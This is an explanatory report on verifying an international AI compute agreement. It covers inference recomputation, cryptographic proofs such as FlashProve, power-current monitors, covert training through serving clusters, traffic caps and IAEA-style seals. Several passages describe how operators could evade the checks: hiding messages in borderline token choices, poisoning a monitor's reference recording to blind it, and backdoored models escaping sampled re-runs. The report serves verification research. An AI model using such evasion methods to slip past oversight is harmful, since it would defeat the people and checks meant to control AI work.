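Nobody has tested the complete design in hardware. A software simulation of the warden handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data center link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have used network switches to build wardens that run at that link speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

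### Re-running a sample

A check of recorded work has five steps:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random from the record.
2. The prover brings the matching data into an isolated room at its site, along with the weights and the settings it used.
3. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, and the weights against the allowlist.
4. They re-run each request and compare the result with the recorded answer.
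5. Only the verdict leaves the room.

If the data are missing or don't match their hash, the prover has failed the check. A different answer is harder to interpret because it could come from an unapproved model, a wrongly recorded setting or a hardware fault, so the parties would have to investigate.

Re-running an answer can take less time than producing it, because the verifier already has the answer and can process all its tokens in a single pass instead of generating them one at a time.

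Matching answers are evidence that the approved weights were on the declared hardware, because the taps show which group of chips the answers came from. Matching answers sampled over a month are also evidence that the weights did not change in that time. This evidence is weaker than a hash of the weights, because two different models can give the same answers to nearly all prompts. A backdoored model may answer exactly like the approved one until someone uses the trigger, and a random sample is unlikely to include the trigger.

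Cankaya's remedy is for the prover to save, along with each answer, a compressed version of some of the model's intermediate results, which can differ even when the answers are the same. The verifier could supply random numbers that determine the compression, so that the prover can't prepare the values in advance.

None of this rules out other work running on the hardware. To address that, Cankaya's draft includes a comparison between the recorded work and what the hardware could have done. If a group of 300 GPUs can generate 600,000 tokens a second and its record shows 540,000, up to 10% of its capacity is unexplained. Honest operators also have spare capacity whenever demand falls, so the comparison gives an upper limit on hidden work but can't show that any took place.

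### Why the same request can give two answers

Models usually choose each token partly at random. For example, a model might give "red" a probability of 60% and "blue" 40%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "red" if the number is below 0.6. A starting number called the seed determines all the draws, so a verifier who has the seed can repeat them. Yet answers can vary even when the software always takes the most probable token, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

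The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits,

(1,000 − 1,000) + 1.23 = 1.23

but

1,000 + (−1,000 + 1.23) = 1,000 − 999 = 1

A GPU splits long sums among many circuits, and how it splits them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it is processing together. Different splits can lead to different rounding, which changes the results slightly and sometimes changes the model's output. For example, if the random number drawn to pick the next word is 0.6 and the probability of "red" comes out as 0.59999 instead of 0.60001, the model writes "blue" instead of "red", and the rest of the answer may change too.

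DiFR, a method published in 2025, allows for accidental mismatches by checking one token at a time. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the recorded answer and computes, at each position, which token the copy would generate next with the same seed. After a mismatch, the check continues from the recorded token, so the rest of the answer can still match. Records from the declared model contain a few mismatches, mostly between tokens with nearly equal scores, while a different model produces more and larger mismatches. DiFR adds no computational overhead for the operator and can reliably detect a switch to 4-bit weights. It should therefore also detect most training that noticeably changes a model's behaviour.

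Accepting close calls lets the prover hide a message in its answers by choosing between two acceptable tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token, based on an experiment with one open model and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Without a check, it could hide about 17 bits per token. The site with 200,000 GPUs produces 400 million tokens a second, so 0.1 bits per token would still let out 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a terabyte model in under three days if the operator controls every answer.

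The alternative is to make inference exactly reproducible. Cankaya and colleagues report that many fast inference programs already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. They add that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for a leading model whose results don't depend on the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. Other operators could record the batch size, a single number, at every step. The verifier could then demand an exact match, leaving the prover no borderline mismatches to exploit.

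An exact match normally requires the same type of chip. Cankaya has shown with a 4-billion-weight model that a program running on an ordinary processor can instead imitate a GPU's order of addition, but the program isn't yet optimised for speed. Any software update can also change the results, a drawback raised in the discussion of allowlists.

### Whose computer runs the check

The computers in the isolated room handle the prover's weights and its users' text. The prover doesn't want its rival's machines to have access to this data, but the verifier can't rely on a check that only the prover's machines perform. Cankaya proposes, as the previous section described, that both sides' computers run the check and release a result only if their results match. The recommended version has at least three computers: one trusted by the prover, one trusted by the verifier and one from a third party.

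A Chinese verifier might still need an American GPU to re-run a large model at a useful speed. Cankaya would pair a fast, untrusted accelerator with a small computer that the verifier trusts. The small computer passes on the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, so a compromised accelerator can't fake a match by copying it. This conflicts with the fast method of re-running, in which the accelerator reads the recorded answer. With that method, the small computer would have to withhold something else, such as the compressed intermediate results.

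The prover mainly fears that the verifier's machine will leak the information it receives. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular ministry used the model last week. But a 256-bit encryption key would take more than 25 years to leak if the parties tolerated ten blocked results a year, each revealing one bit.

The location of the room is also unsettled. A room in every data center would keep the prover's secrets on site, but each room is another place where they could leak. A single shared room is easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its weights and users' data there. The equipment may need only three racks, so either option would cost little compared with the data centers. It is harder to persuade a government that its rival's computer can handle its secrets without revealing them.

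### FlashProve and cryptographic proofs

Cryptographic proofs would make the isolated room unnecessary, because the verifier's machines would never see the prover's data. They work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a prover states that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, this test almost always detects the error. For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the full multiplication takes about 550 billion steps, while the test takes about 200 million.

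Anthropic's FlashProve is a zkSNARK, a proof system whose proofs are short and reveal nothing about the secret data behind them. It has to do more than the test above because the verifier never sees the weights. It uses hash functions to generate the random choices a verifier would otherwise make, so the prover can produce a proof alone and send it later.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that committing to one exact set of weights takes about 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens a second.

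*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving across the tests, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A site with 10,000 GPUs would need at least 720,000 more to prove everything it served. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

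A treaty wouldn't need a proof of every answer. As with sampling chips, the number of checks hardly depends on how many answers there are. Razzaq reports that one H100 proves a batch of 24 requests in a little under four minutes, which gives these costs for an audit:

| Requests proved | False answers ruled out, at 95% confidence | Time on one H100 | Size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | More than 1% | 46 minutes | 5.6 GB |
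| 3,000 | More than 0.1% | 7.7 hours | 56 GB |
| 30,000 | More than 0.01% | 77 hours | 563 GB |

One GPU could therefore audit a month of answers from a site of any size in less than eight hours. Re-running the same 3,000 requests would take only about six minutes of GPU time, but it would also require the isolated room and the computers inside it. For an occasional audit, avoiding both is worth the extra GPU time.

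The percentages refer to declared answers. An operator that used an altered model for only 1,000 out of a billion answers would have a 99.7% chance of escaping detection in an audit of 3,000 answers. The verifier also needs a complete record to sample from, or the operator could leave out the answers it can't prove. Proofs therefore work best together with network taps.

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, which rules out long documents and most work by AI agents. A cheater could run an altered model on just the longer requests, so a verifier would have to check those by recomputation. The software may also contain mistakes. The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound, but they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered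 you* (Constantin, 2026) describes the release as "intermediate progress".

According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable announced a system in August 2026 that handles 16,000 tokens but does matrix multiplications with integers. Cankaya explains that proof systems generally work with integers, whereas AI chips usually use floating-point numbers, so a proved calculation may not exactly match the one that served the user. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to all the intermediate results and reveals only a few that the verifier picks at random. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but a single check is more likely to miss a false answer.

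A valid proof shows that the committed weights produce a particular answer. A series of proofs under one commitment is therefore good evidence that the weights didn't change. It is weaker evidence that those weights were on the declared chips, because any machine with a copy of the weights could generate the proofs afterwards. The proofs also don't show what the chips did between requests, as noted in the first section.

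Companies may pay for further development anyway. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that developers want verifiable inference to protect their deployed models against insiders and tampering, and that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

### Measuring the current

Training that never produces an answer leaves nothing to re-run or prove, but it still uses electricity. A verifier can clamp a probe around a GPU's power cable and measure the current without relying on the operator's software. The optimizer update is the easiest part of training to recognise. During the update, the GPU mostly moves data in and out of memory and calculates little, so the current briefly dips.

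Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded one H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after showing it only the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but it caught the fourth, low-rank adaptation with long stretches of inference between updates, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for a dip in the recordings raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

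A classifier of this kind needs examples of training, and an operator may disguise training in a way the examples don't cover. Kimpson's monitor, described in the first section, avoids this problem by learning only from permitted work. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, and the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing training.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised no alarms during the half hour of inference, which is too short a test to rule out a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. Across 10,000 GPUs, that rate would produce 63,000 false alarms an hour.

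Kimpson's monitor can also fail without warning if the operator trains during the reference recording. The monitor scores each five-second window by how unusual it looks. It sets its alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceed in the reference recording, a separate recording meant to contain only permitted work. If training makes up 5% of that recording, the threshold rises to the scores that training produces.

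Kimpson tested this by adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to 340 windows of permitted work. Detection of one disguised run, in which training and inference shared the GPU without pausing, fell from 100% to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would have seen nothing wrong. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because it still flagged more than 99% of that training. The verifier would have to test the monitor with equally well-disguised training.

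Inspectors would therefore have to control the GPU's software while they made the recordings. They would need more than one session, because with a short reference recorded on a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. The recordings also have to include every permitted kind of work, which would be a lot for an operator that serves many models. When Kimpson left out idling, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, though a mistake like that is obvious.

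Both studies used a single GPU, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. A trillion-weight model is about 6,000 times larger and runs on many chips. Neither study tested training methods that need only forward passes, which might look like ordinary inference.

Measurements of electrical current can support the claim that nothing else ran on the chips, which recomputation and proofs don't establish. They reveal little about the weights, because two models of the same size running on the same software should draw almost the same current. An alarm also doesn't prove that a new model was trained. Kimpson's monitor also flagged harmless work that was missing from the reference, and training runs that discarded every update and so produced no new model.

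Measuring power is more useful when the verifier can also re-run declared work, because the verifier can then estimate how much electricity that work should have needed and look for an excess. Kimpson cites related research in which this sharply reduced the amount of computing an operator could hide. But monitoring a site with 10,000 GPUs requires the 99% accuracy calculated earlier, and experiments on single GPUs can't show whether that is possible.

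## Serving clusters whose outputs train models elsewhere

A cluster that runs only the approved model can still help train another model on hardware the verifier never sees. The approved model can write training data for the other model while its own weights stay as declared, so every attestation is true. A cluster can also generate rollouts (attempts at tasks) for a model that is still in training, but this normally requires loading new weights repeatedly, which an accurate attestation would reveal.

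Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of using more computing power for inference depend on whether that inference serves outside users or feeds a training programme inside the lab. A treaty that restricts training but permits inference is based on the assumption that inference serves outside users.

### Approved models as teachers

An approved model can help train another model even if only text leaves the serving cluster. That text can be training examples (synthetic data), answers for a student model to imitate (distillation), or grades for the student's own answers.

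The site with 200,000 GPUs in the previous section produces 400 million tokens a second. It could write 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the training set for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, in just over ten hours. Training on the text still takes computing power elsewhere, about six operations per weight for each token. A student with 30 billion weights that learned from one trillion tokens would need

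6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 operations.

A hundred hidden GPUs, each running at 40% of 10^15 operations per second, would take about 52 days to perform 1.8 × 10^23 operations. That is well above the 10^22 operations at which MIRI's draft agreement would require oversight, but below the 10^24 at which it would impose a ban.

The student's gains depend on how the operator chooses the training data. Pure imitation mostly produces a copy of an existing model that is cheaper to run, perhaps without its safeguards. Training on only the best answers can achieve more. Suppose the approved model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred tries, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The operator can train the student on only the correct solutions, so that it solves such problems much more often. This would be a real advance in capability during a halt, even though the answers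 used for training were permitted.

Customers can collect outputs from a serving cluster they don't own and train their own models on them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, partly because the American models they distill from would be less capable. If so, a rival can benefit from a served model without access to the hardware it runs on.

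In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) divides the sources of AI progress into computing power, algorithms and data, and argues that a durable halt would have to address all three. Otherwise, advances in one could offset restrictions on another. Attesting the weights on a serving cluster does not limit the data the cluster produces.

### The reinforcement learning loop

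Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of rollouts. One cycle has four steps:

1. The trainer copies the model's current weights to the machines that generate rollouts.
2. Those machines produce several attempts at each task.
3. A program or another model scores the attempts.
4. The trainer updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle starts again.

The second step is inference, and so is the third when a model does the scoring. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) notes that generation dominates the cost of reinforcement learning for language models. A simple count of operations doesn't show this, because generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes six. If the trainer uses only a fraction p of the rollouts, generation's share of the operations is

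2 / (2 + 6p)

Generation accounts for 25% of the operations if the trainer uses every rollout and 87% if it uses only the best 5%. Generation also uses chips less efficiently, because a model produces one token at a time. If a chip performs a quarter as many operations per second when generating as when training, generation's share of chip time rises to 57% and 96%, respectively. Most of the work can therefore run on inference hardware, while a much smaller site does the training.

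### How old the weights can be

In the simplest version of the loop, the trainer waits for the rollouts and the generating machines wait for new weights. Asynchronous systems let both work continuously, so some rollouts come from an older version of the model. A rollout's staleness is the number of updates the trainer has made since the version that generated it.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) tests this by admitting only rollouts up to a chosen staleness limit, and finds that a higher limit slows early learning. Part of the staleness builds up while the model is generating a rollout, and the rest while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Long tasks therefore produce stale rollouts even on a fast network.

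Better training methods can tolerate more lag. *GAC* (2026) compares methods for training on rollouts 16 updates old, using seven reasoning benchmarks. Its own method, which corrects the updates for staleness, scored 53.7% with an 8-billion-weight model, against 53.8% for training on fresh rollouts. Earlier correction methods scored four to five points lower. With rollouts 32 updates old, GAC's method remained stable, but training collapsed with ordinary GRPO, a widely used method that compares several attempts at the same task.

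These results suggest that a declared cluster could support the early part of a hidden training run without loading new weights, while all its attestations remained true. If the run starts from the approved model, the cluster's rollouts are up to date at first, and after 16 updates they come from weights only 16 updates behind the trainer's. A long run makes hundreds or thousands of updates, so the trainer would eventually need rollouts from newer weights, and once the cluster loaded those, the hash would no longer match. If researchers find methods that tolerate a lag of several hundred updates, attesting that weights are unchanged will rule out much less reinforcement learning than it does now.

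The distance between the machines matters less than how stale their weights are. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* describes ECHO-2, a 2026 system that generates rollouts on machines spread over a wide area and lets the user set the maximum staleness. A verifier can't assume that rollouts and training happen in the same building or country.

### Learning without a backward pass

Evolution-based methods need only forward passes. In one common version, n machines each add a different random change εᵢ to the weights w, run the altered model on some tasks and record its score Fᵢ. The new weights combine the changes in proportion to their scores:

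w_new = w + (α / n) × (F₁ε₁ + … + F_nε_n)

where α sets the size of the step. A machine can regenerate each random change from a short seed, so the machines have to exchange only seeds and scores. At 12 bytes per machine, a thousand machines would exchange about 12 KB per update, whereas the gradient for a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight.

Limits on network traffic would barely slow evolutionary training, and a check for backward passes would miss it. But it changes the weights on every machine, or an adapter if the base weights are frozen, so a trustworthy hash of all the weights in use would reveal it immediately. It is less clear how well these methods work for large models. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a 2026 forum post, Joshua Clymer mentions only in passing that evolution might make gradients unnecessary.

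### Sending new weights over a slow link

Clymer asks in a post which safeguards would slow training if the verifier couldn't trust the chips' own reports. A reader suggested regularly checking GPU memory against models known to be finished. Clymer called the idea valid but was looking for measures that don't rely on existing hardware, because such measures seemed more appropriate for an international agreement.

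Clymer considers a country that has declared 95% of its computing power and hidden 5%. The declared chips secretly generate rollouts, and the hidden chips use them to train a model. Clymer bases the 5% on how accurately intelligence agencies have counted concealed assets such as tanks and warheads, where the median error was about 15%. AI chips should be easier to count, but the counts would probably still be imperfect.

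A limit on traffic slows the delivery of new weights to the declared chips. Clymer considers a limit of 100 KB/s for a rack of about 100 GPUs. Google, with the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s, processed 480 trillion tokens a month, or about 6,200 a second per rack of that size. At four bytes per token this is 25 KB/s, close to Clymer's own estimate of 20 KB/s, so the limit leaves some room for ordinary service.

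Clymer then assumes that a 100 GB model can be split into 32 independent experts of about 3 GB each, with one on each server. Sending one expert takes

3 × 10^9 / 10^5 = 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours.

Trainers usually update the generating model every few minutes. Clymer doubts that a delay of a few hours would matter much, because rollouts are getting longer and learning can tolerate old weights. The staleness experiments support this only in part. If each upload takes eight hours and the next one starts immediately, a version is about 16 hours old when its replacement arrives. With one update every five minutes, it is then roughly 200 updates behind, far more than the 32 at which ordinary GRPO collapsed. Keeping the lag to 16 updates would limit the trainer to about one update an hour, so a thousand updates would take six weeks instead of three and a half days. A strict limit would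 therefore slow reinforcement learning considerably without stopping it.

### Three thresholds

Clymer proposes three further safeguards and expects that any one of them would make training with current algorithms impractical.

| Safeguard | Threshold | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computation or memory | More than 95% | The remaining capacity would be no larger than what the country is assumed to have hidden anyway |
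| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | A 3 GB expert needs eight hours to arrive |
| Recomputing outputs | Less than 0.01% of traffic left for covert messages | The trainer would receive only one rollout in 10,000 |

The 95% figure depends on how many chips are assumed to be hidden. If governments could find 98.5% of all chips, as Astral Codex Ten reports, only 1.5% would be hidden. Leaving 5% of the declared capacity unexplained would then more than quadruple what a cheater could use in secret, so the verifier would need to account for about 98.5% of that capacity. This is still less strict than the 99% needed to rule out a single run of 10^24 operations at a site with 10,000 GPUs, because Clymer aims to slow frontier training as a whole.

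Wiping every few minutes is far beyond what Amodo's tests suggest is possible, since a wipe without disks would take an estimated 43 minutes. Such frequent wipes would also be less effective against small adapters than against whole experts, because the four rank-1 adapters described earlier total 128 KB and would arrive in just over a second at 100 KB/s. Wipes would therefore have to be combined with a check on what the chips load.

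The third threshold concerns rollouts leaving the cluster. By recomputing outputs, the verifier would detect answers from an unapproved model unless they were rare enough to pass as errors. Clymer says current prototypes tolerate an error rate of about 1%, and suggests a trainer could manage with the most useful 1% of rollouts. But the post also cites evidence that learning begins to suffer when the trainer keeps only one rollout in 16, or about 6%. A 1% limit may therefore hurt a cheater's training more than Clymer suggests.

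Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a check that accepts close calls still lets 0.1 of the 17 bits per token leak, or about 0.6%. Reducing the leak to 0.01% would require a limit of 0.0017 bits per token, about 60 times less. Exactly reproducible inference could probably achieve this, provided the operator has no other way to send messages.

Clymer first called it an open question whether governments could install such measures on short notice. In a later edit to the post, made after more thought and conversations, Clymer considers it feasible to develop them quickly and expects prototypes of some within a few months. Clymer lists proof of memory and recomputation there as probably workable but doesn't mention wipes.

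Clymer estimates that finding algorithms that get around these safeguards would take at least a year, if it is possible at all. This estimate assumes that human researchers do most of the work. If an agreement began while AI systems were rapidly inventing new algorithms, Clymer sees no fundamental reason why restrictions on communication would keep working.

### Traffic limits

Traffic limits are the easiest remedy to install. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested one on two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. Inference sent about 10 KB a second between the servers, while training sent 1 to 3 GB a second. They then tried DiLoCo, in which each server trains alone for many steps before the servers combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still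 produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second, which an alarm set at 1 MB a second easily caught.

In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, image generation reached 700 KB/s, close to the limit, and loading an approved model exceeded it. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so a cheater could send data between readings. It also ran on the prover's own machines, where its readings would be trivial to falsify. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that limits may not work against reinforcement learning or low-rank adaptation, which they did not test.

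Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* goes further and proposes dividing a data center into "pods", each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. A router sends each request to a random pod, and pods can't contact each other directly. In the company's example, a rack of 72 GPUs serves a model with 6 trillion weights, and traffic is capped at 125 MB/s.

A cheater who wanted to train a model ten times larger would have to spread it over at least 16 pods. Each token of training text would cross between pods 15 times on the way forward and 15 times on the way back, and the random router would deliver the data to the right pod only once in 16 tries. Lucid Computing estimates the slowdown as

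τ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

Here τ is the 12,000 tokens a second that a pod could process without the cap, S is the number of pods, b is the 32 KB sent at each crossing, f is the chance of reaching the right pod and β is the cap. The result is about 1,500. If the cheater compressed the data fourfold, the result would be about 370, and the company uses 350 as a cautious minimum.

An operator who could choose which pods were behind which router could reduce the slowdown to a factor of about 25, so auditors would have to reassign the pods at random. Lucid Computing used an AI research tool for the analysis and has not yet built the design. It says the estimate doesn't cover models that fit in one pod, or reinforcement learning within a pod.

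The proposed caps differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which matters greatly for how quickly new weights could arrive:

| Cap | 488 MB adapter | 3 GB expert | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer, 100 KB/s per rack | 81 minutes | 8.3 hours | 116 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 1 MB/s between servers | 8 minutes | 50 minutes | 11.6 days |
| Lucid Computing, 125 MB/s per pod | 4 seconds | 24 seconds | 2.2 hours |

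Lucid Computing's cap is high because it allows for images, long conversations that are resent with every request, and a safety margin. It would seriously hinder training a much larger model but barely hinder updating a small one. To slow reinforcement learning, a treaty would need a cap closer to Clymer's, and services that handle many images or videos might then have to run on separate hardware with other checks.

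Low-communication training is also improving. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant 72B, a model with 72 billion weights that about 20 participants, each with eight GPUs, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers say it performs competitively with models trained in one place with similar or greater computing power. At six operations per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, almost half of MIRI's threshold. Clymer adds that a developer could use each rack to train small experimental models and send out only the results, so research might continue even if no one could train a large model.

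A cap on output can't stop an approved model from writing training data. The answers that contain this data are the same size as answers to ordinary users, so a cap low enough to block them would also block ordinary answers and end the service.

### Rules on the use of outputs

A treaty could instead restrict how the outputs are used. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the figures. Their sample disclosure says that a company used 19% of its computing power to serve customers and trained on 2% of that work. A treaty could cap the second figure or require it to be zero.

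The auditors would start from a database that lists each job's GPU-hours and details such as its type, user, model and data. A supplement on auditing argues that additional measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. That is just short of Clymer's threshold of 95%. But even a fully accurate entry for serving customers may not show what a customer later did with the answers.

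*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that aggregate figures, such as the share of computing power spent on training, reveal too little about whether a state is secretly developing AI, and that the verifier needs evidence about individual jobs. With such evidence, inspectors could at least see which accounts received unusually large volumes of text and ask the operator why.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. According to the proposal, they could probably verify limits on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, without any power to run the company's systems. They would have a good chance of noticing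 a team that trained on a served model's answers, because such a project needs staff, code and discussion. They would not see a secret government laboratory that bought the same answers through a front company.

Rules on outputs would work best against companies that operate openly. They could make it harder for a state to collect data by requiring operators to identify large customers and limit how much text each can buy. The state could still spread its purchases over many accounts or use its own serving cluster.

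### Compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes verifying that a workload is compartmentalized, a property that inference has and frontier training lacks. A workload is compartmentalized if it divides into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation. Every job starts from the same frozen copy of the weights and code.

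Anyone with the frozen model files can reproduce an answer to a user from the prompt, which takes up only about 2 MB even at a million tokens. Training takes far more data to reproduce because each step builds on the ones before. Reproducing one step for a trillion-weight model requires the current weights and the optimizer state, which take up about 16 TB at 16 bytes per weight, 8 million times the size of the prompt. A cheater could try to reproduce the whole run from its original data instead, but a trillion tokens of training text take up 2 TB, a million times the size of the prompt, and the computation would grow on a similar scale.

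The verifier can check this property by having the prover re-run randomly chosen jobs within the agreed limits. It doesn't need to see the weights or understand the program. Reuter and co-authors argue that a data center could not pass this test while carrying out a frontier training run. Their argument is based on the size of the data, so it applies even to algorithms disguised to fool the test.

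The method would be a strong check on a cluster that generates rollouts for a model in training. A new 3 GB expert is 1,500 times larger than the permitted 2 MB input, so it could enter only as part of the frozen files, and the parties could restrict how often those change. A 128 KB adapter would fit within the input limit, however. To exclude it, an agreement would also have to specify that the approved program treats inputs as text and never as weights, which would again require an allowlist of code.

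A cluster generating synthetic data passes the test without any trick, because each answer is a small, separate job. None of the technical measures considered here can distinguish an answer that a person will read from one that will train a model.

### Whether to verify inference first

Two further approaches could address training outside the declared cluster. One is to find more of the hidden chips. The other is to allow some training under inspection, so that states have less reason to hide it. Lui calls this inspection "training verification". It would check, for example, that a run stayed below an agreed number of operations. Lui considers it arguably more demanding than verifying inference.

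In a post on December 1, 2026, Lui cautions against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, which researchers increasingly favour. Lui doesn't call that work useless or recommend that everyone switch to training verification. The warning applies well to synthetic data, because even a perfect inference-only system would leave a state free to train on the approved model's answers with any chips it had hidden.

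Training verification may also be closer than many people assume. Rules based on training computation currently rely on companies' own reports, as Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) observe in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They argue that zero-knowledge proofs, the family to which FlashProve belongs, are practical for the largest models, while recent policy studies regard them as promising but impractical at that scale. Their position is hard to defend because FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving to prove inference, which is a simpler task than proving training.

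The argument for verifying inference first is mostly that governments would have to give up less. David (in Somerville) expects better verification tools to make a treaty more likely by reducing what it would require them to sacrifice. If training stops and nobody can verify inference, hospitals, companies and ministries lose the models they use every day, whereas the immediate loss from being unable to verify training falls mainly on developers. Tools for verifying inference also have commercial buyers. Anthropic points out that users can't currently tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the answers.

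For an agreement in the next year or two, it makes sense to build inference verification first, because it would let data centers reopen and many of its parts, such as network taps and recomputation, would also be useful for checking training. But it should not get the whole budget. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes its proposed agreement as technically sufficient for today's methods but warns that new methods would weaken it. In a halt lasting many years, people training models in secret would have time to collect outputs and develop algorithms that need fewer chips, so work on verifying training and finding undeclared hardware would have to begin well before the inference system was finished.

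## IAEA seals and continuity of knowledge as a template

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, measures a container of uranium and leaves it with a state it may not trust, the agency needs to know months later that the container still holds the same uranium. The IAEA therefore tries to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has altered or replaced an item since inspectors verified it. A verifier of declared inference hardware could copy much of this method, but weights differ from uranium in ways that change which parts of the method matter most.

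### How a verified item stays verified

The procedure has four steps:

1. Inspectors measure the item.
2. They put a seal on its container, point a camera at it, or both.
3. They return later to check the seal and review the recordings.
4. If the seal is intact and the recordings have no gaps, the earlier measurement still stands. Otherwise, they measure the item again.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything at each visit, which would be slow and not very precise. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, puts the error of instruments that leave the material intact at 1–10%. Laboratory analysis of samples reduces this to 0.1–1%. For 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% U-235, the isotope that bombs need, a consistent 10% error would amount to 26 kg of U-235, and the IAEA considers 25 kg enough for a bomb.

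*Containment and Surveillance* (2021) describes a safeguards agreement under which the IAEA may apply seals and install cameras only if its detailed arrangements with the inspected side provide for them. A treaty on AI hardware would need similar clauses, because inspectors would not otherwise have the right to attach seals to a server.

Some items are very hard to measure a second time, such as spent reactor fuel stored in thick casks that nobody wants to reopen. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, notes that inspectors cannot re-verify a cask once someone has removed its seals and put it underground.

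For such items, the IAEA uses two devices that work on different principles, such as a metal seal and a fibre-optic seal, or a seal and a camera. If each device misses a tampering attempt 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. Two identical seals would not give this benefit, since someone who learned to open one could open the other.

### What seals and cameras record

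The most common seal is a copper and brass cap about the size of a coin. The inspector threads a wire around the item, brings the ends into the base and snaps the cap on. According to the IAEA, each cap has a number and a unique marking, which inspectors record before using the seal. At the next visit, they replace the seal and take the old one back to headquarters in Vienna, where specialists check that it is genuine and undamaged.

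| Seal | What it records | How inspectors authenticate it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | That someone has opened it, but not when | Specialists in Vienna compare its markings with the record |
| Fibre-optic (Cobra) | That someone has opened it, but not when | A reader photographs the pattern of light from fibres that the seal cut at random as it closed |
| Electronic (EOSS) | The time of every opening and closing of a fibre-optic loop | Inspectors read its cryptographically protected log |
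| Field-verifiable passive seal | That someone has opened it, but not when | A reader checks it on the spot |

The field-verifiable seal is meant to replace the metal cap seal, which the IAEA has used in various forms for more than 50 years, as Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) note in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*. Inspectors can check the new seal on site and learn the result before they leave. Retiring an old design also helps because the longer a seal is in use, the more time an adversary has to find a way around it. The IAEA produced the new seals for pilot use and planned to expand their deployment from 2023.

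The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021. Most need no power. Around 2006, the agency used about 30,000 unpowered seals a year and about 2,000 powered ones. In an older count, it also had more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Its newer cameras have tamper-indicating housings and long-lasting batteries, and three layers of cryptography protect their data.

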